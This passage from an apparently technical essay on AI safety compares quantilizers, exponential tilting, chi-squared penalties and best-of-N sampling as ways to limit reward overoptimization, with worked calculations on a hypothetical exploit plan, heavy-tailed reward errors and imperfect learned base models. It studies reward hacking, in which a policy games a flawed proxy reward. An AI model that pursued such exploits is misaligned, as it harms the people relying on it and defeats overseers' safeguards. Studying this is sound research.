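The 2024 paper also conjectures that the two methods follow the same law for atypical outputs. This is doubtful for outputs that score far above the usual level, where the methods can differ greatly even if their typical behaviour is similar. For example, the reward might be the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses. A tilt that raises the share of heads to 75% has a KL divergence of 13.1 nats, which corresponds to a best-of-N with N ≈ 480,000. Under the tilt, the probability of 100 heads is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Best-of-N cannot multiply any sequence's probability by more than N, so its probability of 100 heads is at most about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. These probabilities differ by a factor of nearly a trillion, and the factor grows exponentially with the number of tosses.

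### Equal KL divergence, unequal risk

In the running example, the tilt with β = 1 has a KL divergence of 4.46 nats, slightly less than the 0.01-quantilizer's 4.61. The tilt is therefore the more cautious policy by this measure, even though it writes the exploit 51% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

How much protection does each kind of divergence provide against a rare event? The following caps come from an original calculation. Let p₀ be the event's probability under the base distribution and p its probability under some policy. Merging all outputs into two outcomes, the event and everything else, never increases a divergence. The two-outcome divergence must therefore stay within the limit on the whole policy:

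- KL divergence: p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)] ≤ KL(π‖π₀)
- Chi-squared divergence: (p − p₀)²/[p₀(1 − p₀)] ≤ χ²(π‖π₀)
- Max divergence: p/p₀ ≤ exp(D∞(π‖π₀))

A 0.01-quantilizer with no ties at its cutoff has a KL divergence of ln 100, a max divergence of ln 100 and a chi-squared divergence of 99. Solving each inequality for p gives the largest p that any policy with the same value of that divergence could have.

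| Base probability of the event | Cap from KL | Cap from chi-squared | Cap from max divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.28 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

These caps are the tightest possible from this information, because a policy that raises the event's probability to the cap and scales down the probabilities of all other outcomes in proportion meets the limit exactly. A tilted policy can come close to the worst case for KL divergence. With a divergence of exactly 4.61 nats, which requires β ≈ 0.99, it writes the exploit 53% of the time, close to the cap of 57%.

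The KL cap shrinks so slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the event's rarity. A slightly looser form of the cap is

p ≤ [KL(π‖π₀) + ln 2]/ln(1/p₀)

If p₀ starts at 1 in 10,000, making the event 10,000 times rarer only doubles the denominator. The chi-squared cap falls roughly in proportion to the square root of p₀, and the max-divergence cap falls in proportion to p₀ itself.

Now suppose that rarer events are more harmful, so that the base distribution's expected harm stays at 0.1 in all three rows. The max-divergence cap limits the policy's expected harm to 10 in every row. Across the three rows, the chi-squared cap allows about 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the KL cap allows about 570, 38,000 and 2.8 million. If a designer knows only that the base distribution causes little harm on average, neither a KL cap nor a chi-squared cap puts a fixed ceiling on the policy's expected harm.

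### Getting a cap from the range of the reward

One reply is that rewards have a limited range in practice, which also limits the tilt's density ratio. The normalizer Z is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward, and the numerator is at most exp(r_max/β). Hence

π*(x)/π₀(x) ≤ exp[(r_max − r_min)/β]

This limits max divergence and implies a cost guarantee like the quantilizer's, but the limit is large, so the guarantee is weak. For the table with β = 1, the limit is exp(10), or about 22,000, while the actual largest ratio is 5,113. Raising β can lower the ratio, but it also removes much of the benefit.

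| Policy | Mean proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Largest density ratio | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01-quantilizer | 4.06 | 4.61 | 99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 5.92 | 4.46 | 2,615 | 5,113 | 0.51 |
| Tilt, β = 1.11 | 4.07 | 2.70 | 960 | 3,096 | 0.31 |
| Tilt, β = 2.08 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 100 | 0.01 |

With β = 2.08, the tilt has the same maximum density ratio (100) and expected cost (10) as the quantilizer, but its mean reward is only 0.71. The quantilizer's mean reward is nearly six times as high because it gives both the excellent plans and the exploit a ratio of 100. The tilt gives the excellent plans a ratio of only 5.6, because raising that ratio would push the exploit's above 100.

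With β = 1.11, the tilt matches the quantilizer's reward using only 2.70 nats, which illustrates how tilting gets the most proxy reward per nat. But it needs fewer nats partly because it produces the exploit 31 times as often.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, 2024) give the same exponential limit for rewards between 0 and R, and note that in general the tilt can come close to it. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization and propose adding a chi-squared penalty. The resulting optimum's density ratio is at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. With R = 10 and β = 1, this expression is 11, while the exponential limit is about 22,000. The comparison overstates the gain somewhat, since the same β makes the combined penalty much stricter. In the running example with β = 1, the combined penalty cuts the exploit's probability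 to about 0.0009 but also the mean reward to about 0.5.

It is fairer to compare the methods at the same chi-squared divergence. The policy that maximizes reward under a chi-squared limit has a density ratio that is zero below some reward and rises linearly above it. At a chi-squared divergence of 99, which is that of the 0.01-quantilizer, this policy would write the exploit 3.7% of the time and earn a mean reward of 4.15. It is a compromise between the two methods, with slightly more reward than the quantilizer and nearly four times the expected cost.

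Huang and colleagues have a good reason to prefer chi-squared divergence for their own problem, which is error in a learned reward model. If the model's mean squared error on the base distribution's outputs is ε², then its mean absolute error on another policy's outputs is at most ε√(1 + χ²). The multiplier √(1 + χ²) is 10 for the 0.01-quantilizer and about 51 for the tilt with β = 1. Engineers train reward models on samples from the base distribution, so it is reasonable to assume a small mean squared error there. For harm, a small mean square is a stronger assumption than a small mean, and it fails in the four-plan table, where the mean harm is 0.1 but the mean squared harm is 100.

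### A case where tilting does better

The running example favours the quantilizer because it was built around an exploit. The comparison below, again an original calculation, instead uses a proxy reward equal to true utility plus an error. True utility and the error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 under the base distribution. There is no exploit and no further hidden cost.

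The proxy reward has variance 2. True utility and error contribute equally to a high score, so half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. At 4.61 nats, the results are:

- **Tilting**, with β ≈ 0.47, raises the proxy by √2 · √(2 × 4.61) ≈ 4.29 and true utility by about 2.15.
- **The 0.01-quantilizer** raises the proxy by √2 times the average of the top 1% of a standard normal distribution, or about 3.77. True utility rises by about 1.88.

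At the same KL divergence, the quantilizer gains about 12% less true utility than the tilt when q = 0.01, 18% less when q = 0.1, and 6% less when q = 0.000001. To match the tilt's gain of 2.15 in the first case, the quantilizer would need q ≈ 0.0031, which raises its cap on the density ratio from 100 to about 320.

The tilt has no cap here because a normal distribution has no highest reward. This does no harm in the example, since the only error is spread smoothly over all the outputs. Giving up the 12% protects against a concentrated harm. Designers usually choose a quantilizer because they cannot rule out such harms, but a designer who could would be right to keep the 12%.

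### Several rounds of optimization

Engineers often train a model in stages, and they may use the model from each stage as the base distribution for the next. Quantilizing and tilting then both move the model further from the original base distribution with each stage. If the score stays the same, quantilizing twice with q = 0.1 is equivalent to quantilizing once with q = 0.01, because a tenth of the top tenth is a hundredth. For tilting, the values of 1/β add, so two rounds at β = 2 are equivalent to one round at β = 1.

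Density ratios multiply from round to round, so the total max divergence can never exceed the sum of the rounds' max divergences. The total KL divergence, however, can exceed the sum of the rounds' KL divergences. In the running example, the first round at β = 2 has a KL divergence of 0.17 nats, and the second has a KL divergence of 1.71 nats from the first. These add up to 1.88, but the final policy is 4.46 nats from the base distribution. Limiting the max divergence of each round therefore limits the total, but limiting the KL divergence of each round does not.

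### What each method bounds

The difference between the methods comes down to what a designer must know about hidden harm to turn a limit on divergence into a limit on expected cost. For any non-negative cost c, three inequalities hold, where E₀ and Var₀ are the mean and variance under the base distribution and s is any positive number:

- Max divergence: E_π[c] ≤ exp(D∞) · E₀[c]
- Chi-squared divergence: E_π[c] ≤ E₀[c] + √(χ² · Var₀[c])
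- KL divergence: E_π[c] ≤ (1/s) · (KL + ln E₀[exp(s·c)])

Bounding the expected cost with max divergence requires only the trusted distribution's mean cost, which its definition provides. Chi-squared divergence also requires the variance of the cost. KL divergence requires the mean of an exponential of the cost, which a single terrible and very rare output can dominate. A record of ordinary behaviour is unlikely to contain enough such outputs to estimate that mean.

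A quantilizer is therefore a bounded optimizer in the sense that matters for unseen harm, because it limits how much any non-negative cost can grow. Threshold conditioning is bounded in the same sense once q is known, but if a designer fixes τ, the base distribution determines the size of the bound.

Exponential tilting and KL-regularized reinforcement learning at its optimum are bounded in a different sense, because they limit only the average logarithm of the density ratio. They also have a useful version of the quantilizer's guarantee when the reward is pass/fail or its range is small compared with β. They generally lack one when the reward is graded and β is small, even if the base distribution is fully trusted and the training is perfect.

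## What each method does when the reward is wrong

Suppose the base distribution is fully trusted and only the reward is wrong. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. The true utility a method gains then depends on how often X is extremely large and whether X is related to V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies both factors for KL-regularized training and threshold conditioning.

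### Light and heavy tails

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−sx) for every positive s. Otherwise it is light-tailed. A normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is light-tailed. It exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws and exceeds 10 less than once in 10²³ draws. An error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, is heavy-tailed. It exceeds 5 once in 125 draws and exceeds 10 once in 1,000.

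### Large proxy gains at almost no KL divergence

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that distribution. They choose a large value t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for a constant c. Those outputs score at least t, so they add at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln[1/P(U > t)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

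The table applies this with c = 10 to a proxy reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The mean proxy reward rises by about 15 in every row.

| t | Probability of scoring above t | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Largest density ratio | Most that mean true utility can rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 0.20 |
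| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00029 | 10⁸ | 10¹³ | 0.024 |

The last column assumes that V is normal with standard deviation σ = 1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that a policy with KL divergence K can then raise the mean of V by at most σ√(2K). The bound comes from minimizing the right side of E_π[V] − E₀[V] ≤ K/s + sσ²/2 over s > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if V is light-tailed, its mean returns to the base average as the KL divergence goes to zero. In the last row, almost all of the proxy gain must therefore be error.

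None of these results assumes that V and X are independent. They also apply to language models, because a model that writes one token at a time can in principle produce any distribution over finished texts. But the results show only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist and the KL-regularized objective has no maximum. A real language model has a limited output length, so its rewards are bounded and Z is finite. But if a few texts have enormous rewards, they dominate Z, and the tilted policy produces little else.

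A quantilizer with fixed q uses only the ranking of the scores, so its cost guarantee holds however large the highest scores are. The guarantee also limits the mean size of the error to 1/q times its mean under the base distribution, which is useful as long as that base mean is finite. With q = 0.01, the proxy reward in the table averages about 7, compared with 1.5 under the base distribution. Every policy in the table exceeds the quantilizer's cap of 100 by a factor of at least 1,000.

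### Raising the threshold

Threshold conditioning can select for error rather than true utility, even though it never exceeds its 1/q cap. If true utility V and error X are independent, as Kwa and colleagues assume here, the probability that V = v given U ≥ t is proportional to the base probability of v times P(X ≥ t − v).

For a heavy-tailed error, this second factor barely depends on v when t is large. In the 1/x³ example with t = 1,000, an output with v = 3 needs an error of 997 instead of 1,000, which is only 0.9% more likely. Conditioning therefore leaves the distribution of V almost unchanged, and its mean returns to the base average. The full proof also has to show that three other cases contribute almost nothing:

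- V is very negative, which is rare to begin with.
- V and X are both moderately large. A heavy-tailed sum usually becomes large through one huge term.
- V alone is large enough to pass. The theorem assumes that V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so this is much less likely than a huge error.

The theorem also requires the error to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which the 1/x³ example meets.

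A very light-tailed error has the opposite effect. To reach the threshold t, an output with V below some level c needs an error of at least t − c, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for any output with V above c + 1. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, then as t rises, an error of at least t − c − 1 becomes arbitrarily many times more likely than one of at least t − c, so the share of selected outputs with V below c shrinks to zero. If V has no upper limit, this holds for every c, and mean true utility grows without limit.

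The next table, an original calculation, compares the two cases when V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Threshold | Mean true utility, standard normal error | Mean true utility, 1/x³ error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a threshold of 3 corresponds to a quantilizer with q ≈ 0.095, and a threshold of 10 to q ≈ 0.001. The stricter quantilizer has a looser cost guarantee and gets less true utility. With the normal error, stricter thresholds keep increasing true utility in theory, but the base distribution would reach a threshold of 100 less than once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ draws.

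An error with an exponential tail falls between the cases covered by the two theorems. If the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), conditioning on ever higher thresholds reweights the distribution of true utility V by e^V, so mean true utility approaches 1.

Exponential tilting gives a similar result for light tails. Kwa and colleagues state that if V and X are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the mean true utility of the KL-regularized optimum grows without limit as β approaches 0. The last step of their printed proof assumes the conclusion, but a short proof follows from the independence of V and X. The factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so V and X stay independent after tilting, and V has the distribution it would have if the reward were exactly V. Its mean therefore rises without limit as β approaches 0. Z must be finite at every β, which holds for normal errors but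 not exponential ones.

Independence is a strong assumption. In the four-plan table, the largest error and the worst true utility belong to the same plan, so the theorem about light tails does not apply. The assumption is also hard to weaken. Kwa and colleagues consider a normal V and an error that averages zero at every value of V and is nonzero only when V lies between −1 and 1, where its standard deviation is twice that of V. Almost all high scores then come from this range, so mean true utility cannot grow without limit. The counterexample works even though the limit is 1, not 0 as they state, because outputs near the top of the range need a smaller error to pass.

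### Measurements of two reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails: Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models are small and old by current standards. The team used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat.

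The Pythia model's scores were approximately normal, and so were Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. This evidence favours light tails, but it comes from the whole reward, not the error alone. Samples of this size also give little information about outputs rarer than one in tens of thousands, such as the exploit in the running example, which would appear fewer than two times on average in 16,000 draws.

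They therefore also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.2377, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70. Suppose a policy writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is about

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

The paper prints the second term with a minus sign, which would make the divergence negative, but its total of 13.35 is right. Its stated reward gain of 0.0257 is correct only if the base reward is −0.3329. With the signs as printed, the base reward is positive and the gain is 0.019. Either gain is tiny. If Starling's rewards were normally distributed, conditioning with the same KL divergence would raise the mean by about 4.9 standard deviations. This sequence therefore gains little reward for its KL divergence, although a better search might find one that gains more.

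Kwa and colleagues produced the failure by deliberately adding a heavy-tailed error to the reward. They trained Pythia 1B with a bonus based on how often it wrote "the", and adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. The proxy reward passed 10⁹, and the text filled up with "the". They point out that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

### Overoptimization curves

A light-tailed, independent error cannot explain the results that Gao and colleagues reported in 2022. With independent normal noise, the gold score should rise with the proxy score by the fraction Var(V)/[Var(V) + Var(X)], and never fall. Gao and colleagues found that it did fall. For reinforcement learning, it followed

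d(α − β ln d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). They had fitted their separate curve for best-of-n sampling on data up to n = 1,000 before they tested it at n = 60,000, so its success there was a true prediction.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the paper warns that this finding may depend on its training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the earlier paper's formula for gold score as a function of KL divergence also fits methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward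 model.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and utility causes the decline, but they cannot rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score reachable with a proxy grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or √M. But for the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for √(ln M).

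The theory assumes independent normal gold rewards and implies that the KL divergence should grow in proportion to ln M, where M is the amount of data. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. Best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting gave similar results, but the tilt only reweighted the 8,192 answers already drawn. Its KL divergence from that pool could not exceed about 9 nats, so the experiment could not show how the methods behave on very rare outputs, where tilting and quantilizing differ most.

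In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) ask when the decline is inevitable. They prove that for a family of methods that includes best-of-n and exponential tilting, and for any bounded true reward, mean true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases.

That claim is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-n, mean true reward rises from 0.40 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45 and then climbs toward 1. The claim holds if average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as it does in the four-plan table.

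Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to justify searching for a single peak in true reward. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs with known true rewards and finds the setting at which more optimization stops helping. In their main experiment, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with 25% of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found a setting near the peak. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best choice was the base distribution. The calibration sample must contain the harmful outputs, so the algorithm would miss a sufficiently rare exploit.

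Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number of others and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the exponential tilt with the same mean reward. They make the rewards uniform by converting scores to percentiles, so the method approximates a tilt of the percentile, not of the original score.

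That conversion also has a safety benefit, because percentiles have no heavy tail. Tilting by exp(100 × percentile), with percentiles running from 0 to 1 and ties broken at random, multiplies any output's probability by at most about 100. In the four-plan table, this gives a mean proxy reward of 3.32 and an expected cost of 9.95. The ordinary tilt with the same cap has a mean reward of only 0.71, while the 0.01-quantilizer has a mean reward of 4.06 and an expected cost of 10. But percentiles don't show how large real gains and losses are. Kwa and colleagues make a similar objection to clipping the rewards of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed.

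### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

As t rises, the chi-squared penalty on the policies in the heavy-tail table grows, while the KL penalty shrinks. If the proxy reward has a finite standard deviation σ, no policy can raise its mean by more than σ√χ², so a policy can't gain unlimited reward at almost no penalty. The bound fails when the variance is infinite, for example when the reward exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5). Limiting the largest density ratio still works in that case, because it requires only a finite mean.

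Laidlaw and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty to guarantee a gain in true reward, provided the proxy has a positive correlation r with it under the base policy. A bound of this kind takes three steps, with all rewards measured in standard deviations from their base averages:

1. Write the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
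2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the mean of the remainder by at most √[(1 − r²)χ²].
3. Subtract this from the proxy gain and divide by r. The true gain is at least (proxy gain − √[(1 − r²)χ²])/r.

The guarantee is stronger for milder optimization. With a normally distributed proxy and r = 0.9, a 0.2-quantilizer is guaranteed to gain at least about 0.59 standard deviations in true reward, while the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is negative. The guarantee does not apply to the four-plan table, where the correlation is negative.

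For agents that act over time, Laidlaw and colleagues applied the penalty to the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action, and trained a second network to estimate the divergence. They tested this method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and language-model training. In every environment, penalizing differences in these shares led to higher true reward than penalizing differences in individual action choices. Chi-squared divergence often did better than KL divergence and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

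Huang and colleagues prove a different guarantee, for errors caused by limited preference data. They assume that rewards are bounded and that people's choices follow a standard statistical model. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. It can do nearly as well as any chosen policy if the number of comparisons is large enough relative to that policy's coverage coefficient, which equals 1 + χ². In the running example, this coefficient is 100 for the 0.01-quantilizer and about 2,600 for the tilt with β = 1, so the same guarantee relative to the tilt would take roughly 26 times as much data. Ordinary methods may need data that cover every policy they could choose. But true reward here means whatever explains people's preferences, so the guarantee does not cover harms that the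 people comparing answers cannot see.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) presents a method for sampling from a chi-squared-regularized optimum without training the model. The penalty's strength is set separately from the number of draws, so drawing more answers does not cause the decline seen with best-of-n.

### Pessimistic reward estimates

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this kind of penalty treats all unusual answers alike, including good ones, and note that it has difficulty outperforming best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They instead lower each answer's score by an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty about it. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts them badly, the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable, so they reduce its score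 in proportion to the squared error.

They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter model and trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the best number of samples, then at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
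| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard but did not eliminate it. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty may help partly because it favors familiar formatting, since in one example it rejected a long wrong answer that also ignored the required format. The main results come from one language model and one fairly weak reward model. Yu and colleagues also prove that their method beats best-of-n when true reward is linear, but only under strong conditions.

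A pessimistic score changes which outputs a method favours but does not limit how strongly it favours them. In these experiments, the number of draws set that limit, so no answer could become more than 512 times as likely as under the base distribution. Under exponential tilting with the same score, a harmful answer that the predictor did not flag as atypical would keep its high score, and its density ratio could be as large as before.

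## How a learned base distribution weakens the guarantee

The quantilizer's guarantee limits its expected cost to 1/q times that of the distribution it samples from. Replacing the trusted distribution with a learned one can weaken this guarantee in two ways. The model may misjudge how often trusted people would produce a given output. Or it may predict its training data accurately, but selecting for a very improbable output picks out the most dangerous of the people or systems that could have written that data. More data and better training reduce the misjudgement but do not change who is most likely to have written an improbable text.

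### What log loss penalizes

Engineers usually train an imitator with log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each plan a person wrote. If h is the trusted distribution and m is the learned base, the average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by KL(h‖m), which averages over the plans people write rather than the plans the model generates.

Suppose the four-plan table describes the learned base, while careful humans write the exploit with probability 10⁻⁹, not 10⁻⁴, and excellent plans with probability just under 0.01. The model is right about the other two kinds of plan. Its excess loss is about 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0099), or 0.0001 nats. This loss comes from the excellent plans, whose probability the model slightly underestimates. The exploit contributes almost nothing because people almost never write it.

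| Method | Probability of the exploit, starting from the humans | Starting from the learned base |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01-quantilizer, or threshold τ = 4 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 |
| Exponential tilting, β = 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.51 |

The humans' expected cost is 0.000001, so a designer who applied the guarantee to them would expect a cost of at most 0.0001 from the 0.01-quantilizer, but the actual cost is 10.

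Underestimating the exploit's probability increases the loss more than overestimating it. If humans wrote the exploit once in 10,000 plans and the model gave it a probability of 10⁻⁹, the excess loss would be about 0.00105 nats, roughly ten times what it would be with the two probabilities swapped. If the model gave it zero, the loss would be infinite. A model that moves a share δ of its probability to things nobody does, scaling down everything else in proportion, adds only −ln(1 − δ) nats to its loss, or about δ when δ is small, whether those things are harmless or catastrophic. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the penalty on such probability as zero. That is right for the direct penalty, but a small loss remains because the probability has to be taken from things people do.

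This does give a limit, though a weak one. If the excess loss is L nats, the model gives a total probability of at most L to everything that people never do, so a quantilizer gives it at most L/q. For this limit to bring the 0.01-quantilizer back to a probability of 10⁻⁷, L could be no more than a billionth of a nat per plan. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares language models with copies of themselves with weights compressed to 8 bits, and reports a median divergence of 0.44 bits, or about 0.3 nats, per byte of text. That divergence is between two models, not between a model and people, but it is hard to imagine an imitator of human writing getting within a billionth of a nat over a whole plan.

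An engineer also cannot measure L directly. In the example, a perfect model would have a loss of 0.3576 nats per plan and the flawed one has 0.3577, but only someone who already knew the humans' exact probabilities could tell that 0.3576 is the lowest achievable loss. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out more generally that the divergence from the data distribution depends on that distribution's unknown probabilities and cannot usually be estimated. Even if the engineer had both models to compare, 30,000 new human plans with no exploit among them would favour the perfect model by only about 20 to 1.

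Log loss does secure coverage, meaning that the model rarely makes an output much less likely than it is in the data. Chen et al. prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to find good answers. In their graph-reasoning experiments, the KL divergence of trained models grew in proportion to task length, but coverage did not get worse. In the running example, coverage is almost perfect because no plan is more than 1.01 times as likely among the humans as under the model, yet the exploit is 100,000 times as likely under the model as among the humans. Good results from best-of-N therefore show that the model includes good answers, but they are no evidence that it leaves out bad ones.

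Several mechanisms push a model toward this error. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, illustrate one by fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of the data lie around 0 and 10% around 10, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The curve with the lowest log loss has mean 1 and standard deviation 3.2. It puts 23% of its probability between 3 and 7, where only 0.14% of the data lie. Large language models are far more flexible than a bell curve, but they too are smooth functions of their parameters. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* argues that they therefore cannot raise the probability of every training text without also raising that of neighbouring texts. Unfamiliar situations are another cause. Cohen and colleagues point out that a Bayesian imitator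 in such a situation has to give real credence to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has not seen enough to rule them out.

### The bound with an imperfect model

Total variation distance gives a bound that covers every kind of misjudgement at once. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose it is at most ε between the humans and the model. For any event E:

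1. The quantilizer's cap gives Q(E) ≤ m(E)/q.
2. The distance gives m(E) ≤ h(E) + ε.
3. Together, Q(E) ≤ [h(E) + ε]/q.

In the example ε is almost exactly 10⁻⁴, and the exploit reaches the bound at every q shown here.

| q | Promise based on the humans alone | Bound with ε = 10⁻⁴ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 100 |
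| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1,000 |

Once q falls to ε, the bound allows the quantilizer to take the forbidden action every time. More careful humans would not help, because the last column would hardly change even if h(E) were zero.

The corresponding limit on expected cost also requires a maximum possible cost, C, which the original guarantee did not. The expected cost is then at most (E_h[c] + εC)/q, where E_h[c] is the humans' expected cost. Without a maximum, even a tiny error can make the expected cost arbitrarily large. A commenter on Adam Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrote that the quantilizer's guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper bound. This is true for a learned base distribution known only to be within ε of the trusted one, but not for the trusted distribution itself, where a finite average cost is enough.

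The bound can also overstate the risk. If a model wrote ordinary plans 85% of the time instead of 90%, and good plans correspondingly more often, ε would be 0.05 even though the exploit was no more likely. For a particular harm, only the extra probability the model gives to that harm matters. But a designer can measure this excess only for harms that someone has thought of and can recognize, and the original guarantee was attractive because it also covered the others.

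ε grows quickly with the length of the text. Ji and colleagues prove that the distance between two distributions over whole texts is at most the expected sum of their distances at each token. Suppose that at each position a model has one chance in a thousand of writing a token that no person would write there, and otherwise matches people exactly. Over 1,000 tokens, 63% of its texts contain at least one such token, so ε is 0.63 and the bound is uninformative for any q below 0.63. Most of these slips would be only odd word choices, but the bound does not distinguish them from the few that matter, and a quantilizer distinguishes them only by score.

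The imitation error is not divided by q if selection comes before imitation. In his experiments, Carey first ranked the recorded human runs, then trained a network to imitate the best of them. If that network is within ε′ of the selected human behaviour, the probability of an event E is at most h(E)/q + ε′, apart from sampling error in the selection. However, selecting first leaves less data for training. The top 1% of 901 recorded games of the car task is about nine games, and a network that learns from nine games may have a large ε′.

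### Imitators that cannot do what people do

All of this assumes that the model could in principle match the humans. Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives an example where it cannot. A person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can fail exactly as the person does. The person never stacks that slowly, so any chance of a slow success makes the KL divergence of the robot from the person infinite. Failing every time gives a divergence of only ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the robot that minimizes the divergence fails on purpose in every trial.

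This robot does only things the person sometimes does, but it fails twenty times as often, even before any selection by reward. Quantilizing its behaviour would not help, because there are no successes to select. Christiano concludes that an imitator that cannot exactly match the person it imitates offers no guarantee that "it never does anything I wouldn't do". He adds that nobody should want such a guarantee, since the desired behaviour here is something the person never does.

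*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a milder case, in which an AI can solve a Sudoku puzzle directly but not the way a person does. If it learns to imitate how the person fills in the grid, its imitations will usually contain mistakes. A quantilizer that starts from these imitations will rarely solve the puzzle unless q is very small. Errors of omission can therefore reduce safety, because a designer who lowers q to recover the lost ability also multiplies any harmful excess in the model.

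### When the likeliest author is dangerous

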